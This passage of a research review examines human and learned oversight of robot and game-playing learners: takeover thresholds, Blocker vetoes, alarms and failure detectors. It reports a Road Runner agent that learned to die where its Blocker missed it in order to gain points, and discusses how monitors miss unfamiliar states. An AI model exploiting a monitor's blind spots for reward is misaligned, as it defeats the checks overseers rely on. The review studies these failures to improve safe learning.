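To test the threshold, the researchers ran the finished policy in simulation from starting states above and below it. Collisions were 12 times rarer when the car started below the threshold, with roughly one per 1,650 metres compared with one per 130 metres above it. Road departures were 20 times rarer and lasted 1.6 seconds on average instead of 3.7.

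This is good evidence that uncertainty rises with risk in this task, but the test may have been easier than it appears from the figures. The starting positions extended 6 metres to either side of the median, and the road was only 6 metres wide, so some of the cars probably started off the road, where the policy would have had little training and any sensible alarm should go off.

The more recent *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) supports the same conclusion with far more data. It measures uncertainty by repeatedly switching off random parts of a single network. Across 113,000 simulated drives, it reports failures in 1.0% of the least uncertain tenth and 15.0% of the most uncertain tenth. A supervisor alerted to every drive in the most uncertain tenth would mostly be responding to false alarms, since about 85% of those drives succeeded.

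A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure can also miss familiar dangers. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot moving a piece of cutlery close to someone's mouth. The robot may have practised this many times, but a small error still matters. The researchers therefore had their robots ask for help if a state was unfamiliar or if a second network predicted that the task was likely to fail. In a simulated task where an arm had to thread a ring over a peg, policies trained this way succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help. When the researchers removed either signal, the figure fell to 49.

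The threshold also depends on the supervisor. Kelly and colleagues mapped the doubt around the test car for 40 random arrangements of obstacles and compared it with the positions of the obstacles and road edges. Their learned threshold was close to the best possible, but in the arrangement they show in detail, raising it by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe. A supervisor who habitually takes over late would probably log higher doubt and so set the threshold too high. The log also leaves out any dangers the supervisor misses altogether.

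In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to correct for bad timing when a robot requests a takeover. If the expert's first movements undo what the robot has just done, the request probably came too late, and the program lowers the threshold for requesting a takeover. If the policy would have made the same movements as the expert, the request probably came too early, and the program raises the threshold. Kelly and colleagues had no such correction.

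The doubt score did not influence their car either. They used it only to assess the finished policy, and proposed that a future system could hand control to a more cautious controller when doubt exceeds the threshold. The car would then have had a fallback that could trigger without a human's attention.

### Teaching a drone to land

Goecks and colleagues instead studied whether a person should use a limited number of training flights to demonstrate a task, correct the machine, or do some of each. Their method is the first part of a larger scheme, the Cycle-of-Learning, in which the human's role changes as the machine improves. The person first demonstrates the task, then supervises and intervenes. The experiment did not include the planned later stages, in which the person only evaluates the machine's behaviour and the machine also learns by trial and error.

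The task was to land a quadrotor on a small pad on top of a ground vehicle, in a realistic flight simulator. Each flight began at a fixed height and a random horizontal position. A landing counted as successful if the drone came down within half a metre of the pad's centre. The policy set the drone's roll, pitch, yaw and throttle commands. It received 15 numbers describing the drone's motion and the pad's position in the image from the drone's downward-facing camera.

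The supervisor watched video from the drone's camera and held a game controller. While the supervisor held down a trigger, the drone followed the joystick instead of the policy. The computer stored these commands and retrained the policy during the flight, so the supervisor could soon see the effect of a correction. The supervisor also saw the drone respond to each command, unlike Laskey and colleagues' students, who labelled video.

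Four people each trained policies from scratch with 4, 8, 12 and 20 flights, in three ways: demonstrating every flight, only intervening, or demonstrating the first half of the flights and intervening in the second. The researchers then tested each finished policy on 100 landings without human help.

| Training flights | Demonstrations, then interventions | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.75% successful | 54.00% successful |
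| 20 | 90.25% successful | 76.25% successful |

The combination also did better with 12 flights. Across all conditions, it raised the success rate by an average of 12.8 percentage points and used 32% less human data. With 20 flights, it used 38% less. At the drone's rate of 10.5 commands per second, that is about two and a half minutes of human steering instead of four.

As with DAgger, the extra data probably helped because they include recoveries, which good demonstrations lack. But interventions alone gave the worst results. A policy with random initial settings makes the drone behave erratically, and scattered corrections do not teach it a basic landing that it can then improve. Takeovers seem to work best for refining a policy that can already do most of the task. HG-DAgger also started from demonstrations.

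The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the study had only four participants. At 20 flights, the standard errors were 5.6 points for the combination and 2.7 for demonstrations alone. The combination's consistent lead is encouraging, but the same four people produced all of the results. The experiment shows that corrections improve on demonstrations alone. Goecks and colleagues criticise DAgger but did not include it in the comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether takeovers teach a policy more than labels do.

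Needing less data does not save an equal amount of human time, because someone who steers for ten seconds of a flight still has to watch the rest of it. Goecks and colleagues list as a limitation that the human must supervise the drone's actions "at all times". They suggest that a later version could measure its own confidence, and stop and ask for help when confidence is low.

### Whether a takeover makes training safe

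Goecks and colleagues define safe learning as the human's ability to intervene when a catastrophic failure may be imminent. Their drone was safer by that standard than one whose pilot can only supply labels. But the definition only requires that the supervisor be able to intervene, so a supervisor who has looked away from the screen still meets it.

HG-DAgger's equation has the same gap. The switch g is 0, and the policy keeps control, both when the expert has judged a state to be safe and when the expert has failed to notice that it is dangerous. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by saying that the method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

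The driving task shows how little time a supervisor can have. In the simulated test of the doubt threshold, cars started at 4 to 5 metres per second, about the speed of a bicycle, and pointed up to 15 degrees away from straight ahead. At 5 metres per second and 15 degrees, a car moves sideways at about 1.3 metres per second. If it starts in the middle of the lane, its centre is 1.5 metres from the edge of the road, so it can leave the road in less than 1.2 seconds.

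Liang and colleagues report that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to resume control from an automated car across 520 cases in the research literature, and 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers. A few drivers take much longer. These times run from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate movement, so they do not apply directly to HG-DAgger. Its expert was already watching the road, which saves time, but had to notice the problem without a request. Even an expert who matched the faster average would start to steer only as the car reached the edge.

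People also hesitate to take over. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), human experts supervised simulated cars on a motorway, at a roundabout and at a junction. On multiple occasions the expert did not react in time. In other cases the expert saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the driving policy would recover, and sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash. The researchers had asked the experts to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved, but they report that delays also arose without this instruction. Waiting is reasonable when a policy usually recovers, so supervisors may take longer to intervene as the policy improves.

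Late takeovers also produce worse training data. If the expert grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the recording shows how to swerve away from a tree but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect with HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid robot, using a scripted expert whose delay they could control. With equal amounts of expert data, the policy trained on late takeovers failed about three times as often as the one trained on prompt takeovers.

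Taking over very early can be safer but less informative. Zhao and colleagues point out that the recording then contains a long stretch of behaviour that the policy had already mastered. In a real car, an early takeover also prevents the researchers from finding out whether the policy would have recovered.

This assumes that the supervisor is paying attention, which becomes harder with several machines to watch. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once, each threading rings over pegs. Under HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, and the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. When the robots asked for help using the two signals described above, they completed an average of 9.2, even though the participants were also playing a memory game between requests.

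Two older methods in which the robots asked for help did no better than human gating, averaging 5.1 and 3.0. Such requests are useful only if they come at the right moments. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars on a test track warned their drivers about half a second before leaving the lane, far too late for most people to respond. *RESCUE* (2026) points out that an alarm on a robot arm can also predict failure accurately and still come too late for a recovery. More recent designs divide the work between human and machine. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), for example, a learned program decides when interventions happen, and human takeover remains as a backstop.

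Human gating worked well with a single robot and a task that allowed time to intervene. Hoque and colleagues' HG-DAgger policy succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts with a supervisor who could take over. But a ring that jams against a peg stays there until someone frees it, and people are good at noticing this kind of trouble; *Q-OIL* (2026) found that they tend to step in when a robot's progress stalls. A car heading for the edge of the road keeps moving, so its supervisor has less time to react.

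Neither 2018 study provides a comparable figure for danger. Kelly and colleagues counted the collisions and road departures of finished policies that drove without help, and Goecks and colleagues counted unaided landings. Both counts measure how well the policy had learned. Neither team measured how well the supervisor protected the machine during training, which would have required recording every dangerous situation, including those in which nobody intervened, and counting how often the supervisor took over too late or not at all.

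A missed danger would also have done little harm in these experiments. Goecks and colleagues' drone could crash in the simulator without damage, and Kelly and colleagues' car could drive straight through its simulated obstacles. The real hazards around the car were pedestrians and other vehicles that sometimes entered the test area and forced the team to stop. For those, the team had a safety driver as well as the expert with the second steering wheel, so the experiment cannot show how safe the car would have been with only the supervisor that HG-DAgger provides.

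## A game-playing program whose overseer blocks dangerous actions

The supervisors of the test car and the landing drone took over once they saw the machine going wrong. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person instead reviewed every action a program proposed in a video game and could replace it before it reached the game. After about four and a half hours, a second program, which had learned to imitate the person's decisions, permanently took over this review.

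Saunders and colleagues wanted a machine to learn a task without a single catastrophe. They define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. They tested the scheme on three Atari games, where no real harm was possible, and chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes.

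### Why trial and error needs a first error

The game-playing program, called the agent, learns by reinforcement learning. It begins by acting more or less at random, without being shown good moves, and receives points in the game as rewards. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

Saunders and colleagues argue that a "model-free" agent, which does not learn to predict the consequences of its actions, has no information about what an action leads to until it has tried that action or a similar one. If such an agent drives a car, a huge penalty for hitting pedestrians has no effect on its behaviour until it has hit one. An agent with a good predictive model could in principle avoid a danger it had never met, much as chemists avoid substances that nobody has ever been exposed to.

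An agent can make its mistakes harmlessly in a simulator, but people are hard to simulate, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Training the agent to copy a human first gives it a safer start, but it can still drift away from what the human would do, and later trial and error can introduce dangerous behaviour.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of the chances for each decision. If every decision is 99.99% safe, the chance of getting through 10,000 of them is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The paper proves that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking a human mentor for advice or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while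 its rate of questions falls towards zero. Saunders and colleagues' scheme similarly works only if a program can learn the overseer's judgement.

### From overseer to Blocker

The scheme has four steps.

1. The agent starts to play a slowed-down game. The overseer sees the screen and the action that the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its normal reward. All other actions go ahead.
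2. The computer stores each screen and proposed action, with a label that records whether the overseer blocked it. For blocked actions it also stores the replacement and the penalty.
3. The researchers pause the game and train the Blocker, an image-recognition network, to reproduce the labels. They test it on examples that they kept out of its training.
4. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker goes on checking every action for as long as the agent plays.

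In the terms used earlier, the overseer has a veto and is on the loop. If the overseer misses a dangerous action, the action goes ahead and the computer records it as safe. This wrong label teaches the Blocker to make the same mistake. In HG-DAgger, a missed danger left a gap in the data instead, because HG-DAgger stored only what the expert did during takeovers.

The overseer needed an average of 0.8 seconds per observation. Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second, so 48 frames would have passed in that time. Slowing the game gave the overseer enough time to respond, but nobody can slow the events around a moving car. Software can often wait for a person, but Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent may then learn too slowly for the scheme to be practical.

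The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would be appropriate if a missed catastrophe and a needless block were equally bad. The researchers wanted almost no misses and accepted many needless blocks in return, so their method starts with a very low threshold and raises it only until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, the Blocker would stop an action that scored only 0.06. A low threshold does not help when a dangerous action scores close to zero because nothing like it was in the data.

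Blocking an action prevents the harm but gives the agent no reason to stop trying. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a policy unaware of its safety filter could repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. The penalty is meant to discourage such attempts.

The Blocker also needs a replacement for each action it blocks, and the researchers used a simple rule for each game. In Pong, the Blocker always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's move but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again. The Blocker never rejected the action with the lowest danger score, even if every option was bad, so that the agent always had a move available.

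### Results in the three games

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

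The agents still learned to play well, and blocking did not seem to slow them down. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents other than the one it was trained on. One of these agents had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This is a good result, but the rule was very easy because the Blocker only had to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

Road Runner was harder. The player controls a bird chased by a coyote, and the main way to die is to touch the coyote. The bird can easily outrun it on Level 1. But an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than it could on the unfamiliar Level 2. The agent therefore stood to gain from any death the Blocker failed to prevent, and reinforcement learning agents were already known to exploit this.

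With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the rate without oversight. The agent had begun to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike the others. The agent could find this gap without understanding the Blocker, because random exploration produced many ways of dying. It was penalised for those the Blocker caught and earned points from those it missed, so training favoured the ones it missed. The agent reached unseen states because its rewards led it there, rather than through accumulated error as the forest drone did.

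The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so the overseer's mistakes had probably caused many of the earlier deaths. The final rate is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but over 16 million frames it would still mean about 1,600 deaths.

### Punishment without blocking

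Saunders and colleagues also trained a comparison agent that was penalized for catastrophes but had no Blocker to stop it after the human phase ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward the agent could get in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the three games. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence because the learning software reduced every reward to +1 or −1, which kept the penalty small.

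To find the reason, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was there to stop it. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose its actions with some randomness.

| Attempted catastrophes per game | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

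Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. This suggests catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops receiving the penalty, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned from it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A long safe record therefore did not justify removing the Blocker while the agent was still learning.

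### Locally avoidable catastrophes

All the catastrophes in the experiment were "locally avoidable", meaning a correction just before the event could prevent them. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. The overseer only had to recognise that a catastrophe was imminent and know one safe action, which takes no skill at the game.

Losing a point in Pong is different because the ball is often already out of reach when it is about to pass the paddle, and the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent lost points, an overseer would have to recognise that mistake when it happened, while the position still looked harmless. The Blocker would have to learn to do the same from the labels.

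Slowing the game down does not solve this, because the last chance to intervene may pass before the overseer can see any sign of danger. Saunders and colleagues note that driving includes both kinds of danger. A supervisor can correct a car after it starts to drift towards the kerb, but must slow it down before it enters an icy bend.

### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time with a simple formula:

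human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation. The Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, and one observation in 166 showed one, so the overseer's total time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The second number was small because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or well over a year of eight-hour shifts, to teach the Blocker one simple rule, which was to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen. Even at a tenth of a second per observation,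 which the researchers treat as the human limit, the work would take two weeks without a break.

The overseer's labour therefore grows as the agent gets safer. An agent that learns quickly can add to this labour, because it soon stops producing the examples that the Blocker needs. In Space Invaders, after the overseer blocked shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples from all three barriers would take 70 hours of labelling. They avoided this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right, which is often impossible outside games.

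Some dangers also appear only late in a task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, an agent at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching all of those frames would take a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

One proposal was to call the overseer only when the agent comes near danger or enters unfamiliar territory. The program that decides when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Another proposal was to hold back any action that seems to lead somewhere new until the overseer has reviewed it. The overseer would then approve unfamiliar actions instead of watching every action for ones to veto, and could take as long as necessary.

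### Fewer labels since 2025

Later methods need fewer examples and less correction. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person only watches simulated drone flights and stops any that look unsafe. One test used just 25 failures, which the simulator itself identified as collisions. The computer stores the final state of each failed flight. In the simplest version of the method, an alarm goes off when the drone comes within a set distance of any stored state.

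A statistical argument replaces the hand-tuned threshold. The program measures the distance from each of the 25 failures to its nearest neighbour among the others, then sorts the distances. A new failure of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 26 possible places in this ranking. If the alarm distance is the 21st smallest, the alarm will catch on average at least 21 out of 26 new failures, or 81%. The best guarantee with 25 examples is 25 out of 26, which leaves a miss rate of 3.8%. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a thousand, the program would need 999 recorded failures, and no number of failures can guarantee a rate of zero.

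This lowers the number of failures needed in Saunders and colleagues' formula, but not the number of observations per failure. Feldman and colleagues' drone crashed in 52% of its flights, so about 48 flights were enough to produce 25 failures. A drone that crashed once in 10,000 flights would need about 250,000. Simulation makes that many flights practical, but if only a person can recognise the failures, somebody still has to watch the flights.

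Other systems make corrections that a human would otherwise make. In *UniIntervene++*, people controlled a robot arm for 0.77% of its training steps, compared with 54.03% under a method that relied on an operator for routine corrections. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict when the operator of a robot hand would take over, and used the predictions to steer the policy away from states where a takeover was likely. Late in training on a drawer-opening task, the operator's share of control was 1.8% instead of 11.3%.

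As with the landing drone, these percentages don't include the time people spent ready to step in. The remaining takeovers in *UniIntervene++* came mostly during early exploration, when an untrained policy could enter unsafe states. A first catastrophe is also most likely then, so the person still has to do the hardest part of the job. Yin and colleagues add that their predictor reflects the habits of the one operator who trained it, and that an operator who is more cautious or less cautious might have to recalibrate it.

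The threshold in such systems may also serve a different purpose from the Blocker's. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trains a classifier on the five robot-controlled states just before each human correction, and sets its threshold using a statistic that weights the miss rate and the false alarm rate equally. Equal weighting is sensible for improving a robot's skill, but it would be a poor choice where a single miss is catastrophic.

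### Filters in unfamiliar states

Progress on unfamiliar states has been more limited. Feldman and colleagues tested what happens when the stored failures leave out one type of collision. The miss rate rose as that type became more common in the test flights. When the stored failures included both types, even in unequal numbers, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5%.

Their guarantee also assumes that the policy does not change. When they made the drone avoid the region that triggered the alarm, it still collided in 32% of flights, because the crashes moved to the corners of obstacles just outside that region. Collisions fell to 14% of flights when the drone followed its original policy until an alarm and then steered back towards a previously recorded safe flight. Saunders and colleagues' agent changed throughout training, so a guarantee of this kind would not have covered it.

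Another approach is to treat unfamiliarity itself as a danger. Many recent safety filters use a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how such a filter can fail in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They use a simulated car with two forbidden areas, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the model predicts the result of driving into that area, it wrongly shows the car jumping to a safe place, so the filter can classify a dangerous action as safe. They therefore train several predictors and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid, alongside the known ones. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and makes the filter more cautious as the errors grow. This can help only if the model's errors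 can be observed before the harm occurs.

A filter that avoided unfamiliar states might have kept the Road Runner agent out of the top corner, but it might also have kept the agent out of Level 2, all of which was new. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent ask a mentor about unfamiliar states and act alone only in states close to those it has already asked about. The agent can then explore, but it needs a mentor who can answer before it has to act. The paper on *UniIntervene*, the predecessor of *UniIntervene++*, also says human supervision remains important for failures that are rare, unsafe or unlike the training data.

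## Robot arms that learn from human takeovers

Labels, takeovers and vetoes all depend on a person noticing trouble in time and knowing what to do. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute examined how well people do this with robot arms. For *Q-OIL*, they had eight people each supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks that involved picking up, placing and fitting objects. The 24 runs included about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps. All eight participants had operated robots remotely before. They watched one view of the workspace and one of the gripper, and could take over at any time with a hand controller.

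### Scoring a takeover

To judge the takeovers, the researchers needed to know what a good action would have been. For each task they trained a reference policy until it stopped improving, along with a value function, which estimates how close a state is to success. If a competent policy still needs d steps to finish, the value of the state is about γ^d, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The researchers could therefore convert the values at the start and end of a takeover back into steps:

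progress = (steps remaining at the start − steps remaining at the end) / length of the takeover

If the goal is 60 steps away when a person takes over, and 50 steps away after they have steered for 20 steps, the score is 10 / 20 = 0.5. The reference policy would score about 1. A negative score means the person left the robot further from its goal than before.

Of all the takeovers, 83.0% scored below 1 and 30.1% scored below zero. The researchers also compared each human action with the robot's action in the same state. The human's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, while chance would give 50%. People did worse in takeovers than in ordinary demonstrations, so picking up a task halfway through, from a position the robot has reached, seems harder than doing it from the start.

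The scores may understate people's skill. The reference policy favors a particular way of doing each task, so a person who grasps an object from the other side can lose points for a sound plan. The scores also measure only progress towards finishing the task. Someone who backs the arm away from a fragile object gets a negative score, even if that was the right thing to do.

### What prompts people to step in

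When people in this study took over, the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps, but its current action was about as good, relative to the best one available, as at other times. Many simulated supervisors in robot research instead react to a bad action as soon as the robot chooses it.

The researchers turned this into a rule for predicting takeovers and tested it on data they had held back:

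| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were correct | Takeovers that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| The current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guesses at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Stalled progress was the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. The protocol may also have encouraged the pattern, because the participants' role was to intervene when they judged the robot was failing or making too little progress.

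Other studies partly support the finding. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot as it explored an area. Novices waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, and one participant deliberately gave the robot time to solve the problem itself. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who could push a robot arm off its course whenever they liked. Their first corrections came at all stages of the robot's movement. They expected a bonus for successful trials, which gave them a reason not to wait.

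### Stalled robots and dangerous robots

For a supervisor who has to prevent harm, the timing of the takeovers is more worrying than the clumsy steering, because even someone who only has to press a stop button must press it before the damage is done. Waiting for the robot to stall is a poor habit for this job. A stall becomes visible only after it has lasted a while, and a stalled robot, such as one whose ring has jammed against a peg, is often harmless. An arm swinging quickly towards someone's face gives no such cue, and may even look as if it is doing its task. None of the *Q-OIL* tasks included a hazard like this, so nobody knows how many of the eight participants would have stopped the arm.

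A takeover may also need time to become effective. *ROVE* (2026) describes how operators took over a humanoid robot that was putting bread into a toaster or erasing a whiteboard. When a supervisor saw a likely failure, the robot's policy paused. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset then matched their own body and hands to the robot's pose before the supervisor switched control. Even highly skilled operators often hesitated at first or pulled the robot's hand back. The pause was harmless in these tasks, but a machine that cannot safely stand still would lose some of the time available to act while the operator got ready.

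Robots learn poorly by copying takeovers of this quality. *ROVE* trained a policy with HG-DAgger, which copies whatever the human does. The resulting policy often hesitated and performed worse on both tasks than the starting policy. *ROVE*'s own method estimates which recorded actions improved the robot's chances of success and favours those. Over three rounds, it raised the success rate from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task.

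*Q-OIL* gives the robot a small bonus for actions that people took during takeovers. The bonus must not spread to the states just before a takeover, or the robot will learn to get into the kind of trouble that brings a human to help. The method therefore keeps two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and uses only the second to judge what led up to the takeover. With this method, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, compared with none for the best competing method.

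### Robots that ask for help

If people notice trouble late, the robot could ask for help itself, as some road vehicles do. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues tried with three robots at once, checks at every step whether the robot is in an unfamiliar state and whether its chance of success is low.

It measures unfamiliarity by how much several copies of the policy disagree, much as the test car's doubt score did. A separate network estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from its current state, counting later success slightly less. Risk is one minus that estimate. The robot asks for help if either measure exceeds its threshold.

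The user decides how often the robot may ask for help, for example at 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far lie above it. In the simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the robot asked for help at 1.15% of steps because of unfamiliarity and at 0.79% because of risk. The conditions for handing control back to the robot are stricter, which prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth. The risk must fall below its median, and the robot's proposed action must be close to the human's.

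The finished policy threaded the ring in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts when it could ask a person for help. The 73 successes reflect what the policy learned from earlier human help, while the improvement with help reflects what a supervisor adds while the robot is working. Papers often merge these two benefits. The risk and novelty tests contributed to the second benefit as well as the first. With help, policies trained and run without the risk test succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and those trained and run without the novelty test succeeded in 12 of 20. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, the policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

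However, a budget for requests doesn't limit the number of dangers the robot misses. If 5% of a robot's states were dangerous, a budget of 1% for each test would leave most of those states without a request. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. This makes sense for training, but the robot's work is no safer at night. *ASkDAgger*, from 2025, is a better starting point for safety because it can adjust the threshold to reach a minimum success rate or a target sensitivity, which is the share of failures that trigger a request. The robot also shows the teacher its plan and its uncertainty, so the teacher can simply approve a good plan.

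*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a robot that learns when an expert would step in. The expert watches the first two runs and intervenes as needed. A network then learns to score the expert's actions −1, and to score the robot's actions +1 wherever they clearly differ from the expert's. Training also passes scores back to earlier states, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. It asks when its next action scores above a threshold, which is set so that 5% of its past states score higher. As the robot's actions become more like the expert's, the scores fall and it asks less often.

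In simulated driving with 2,000 steps of expert involvement, the new method's policy succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 84% for the expert and 58% for ThriftyDAgger's policy. Without the step that passes scores back, the new method's success rate fell to 57%, so most of its advantage comes from anticipating mistakes.

The expert in these tests was another neural network, which intervened whenever its action differed enough from the robot's. According to *Q-OIL*, people do not intervene this way. Someone who waits for progress to stall would give the robot's network fewer and later examples. Cai and colleagues did not test their method with people.

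### Confidently wrong in an unseen state

ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate comes from a network trained on past states, and Hoque and colleagues say it should be trusted only near those states. Elsewhere the robot relies on its novelty test. But the networks in that test have similar designs and overlapping training data, so they may agree even in a state that none of them has seen. If they all make the same wrong prediction, the doubt score stays low and the robot acts on it.

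Cai and colleagues show a case in which this kind of uncertainty score failed. A car ahead of the robot's car turned sharply right, and the expert judged an intervention necessary, but the score did not reach the threshold for requesting one. On a later curve, the score triggered a request although the robot was driving correctly.

Monitors that read a policy's internal signals can have the same gap. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested such monitors on a real robot. On a task with a stove, the best one caught 8 of 11 failures and gave one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. On a task with cups, the best one caught 8 of 14 failures. It detected all six failures involving the second cup but none of the four involving the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. With so few attempts,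 the results are uncertain, and on the cups task the monitor could be no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

Designers can make an alarm more sensitive by combining several signs of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses one score for unfamiliar observations and another for uncertain actions. An alarm that requires both scores to be high predicts 91% of failures and gives far fewer false alarms than one that requires only one. When a failure could hurt people, the paper suggests the version that requires only one high score, which reacts sooner and catches more failures. This version also works better for a policy that is confidently wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, because its uncertainty score would be low and an alarm that requires both high scores would not go off.

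### Learning what comes before a correction

When a failure detector learns from human corrections, it matters which moments its examples come from. In the October 2026 study *When, Where, and What to Correct*, people made small adjustments to the movements of a humanoid robot's arm as it stacked trays, inserted a marker into a groove and stacked cups. The researchers trained one detector on states during the corrections and another on the five states just before each correction began. In ten runs without a human, the first detector never fired, while the second fired in every run.

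During a correction, the person is already changing how the arm moves, so the first detector had probably learned to recognise the effects of human help, which never appear when the robot works alone. The second learned from states the robot had reached by itself. Its perfect score means less than it seems to, because a run counted as detected if the detector fired at any point, and a detector that fired constantly would have scored the same. On held-out recordings of the marker task, it caught only 17 of the 36 moments when a person began a correction.

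The detector switched on a learned adjustment to the robot's movement instead of calling a human. With this adjustment, the robot succeeded in 27 of 36 attempts across the three tasks, up from 12. This is strong evidence for a better policy, but it does not show how well a person would have responded to the same alarms.

### Why most alarms are false when trouble is rare

Given one moment just before a correction and one ordinary moment, the marker detector scored the first one higher about 85% of the time, a good result on a common measure. But its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, averaged only about 14% across the possible thresholds. Random alarms would have been correct 3.7% of the time, because 3.7% of moments came just before a correction.

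Precision is low because few steps come just before a correction. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps and 370 of them come just before a correction. A detector that catches half of these gives 185 correct alarms. If it also fires at 10% of the other 9,630 steps, it gives 963 false alarms, and its precision is 185 / 1,148, or 16%. Now suppose the robot improves and only 37 steps come just before a correction. The same detector gives about 18 correct alarms and 996 false ones, so its precision falls below 2%, although the detector is no worse.

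In the marker task a false alarm did little harm, since it only switched on a small adjustment. A false alarm sent to a person interrupts them, and someone who finds that 98 of every 100 alarms are false has good reason to stop checking them. Raising the threshold reduces interruptions, but the detector then misses more real failures or reports them later.

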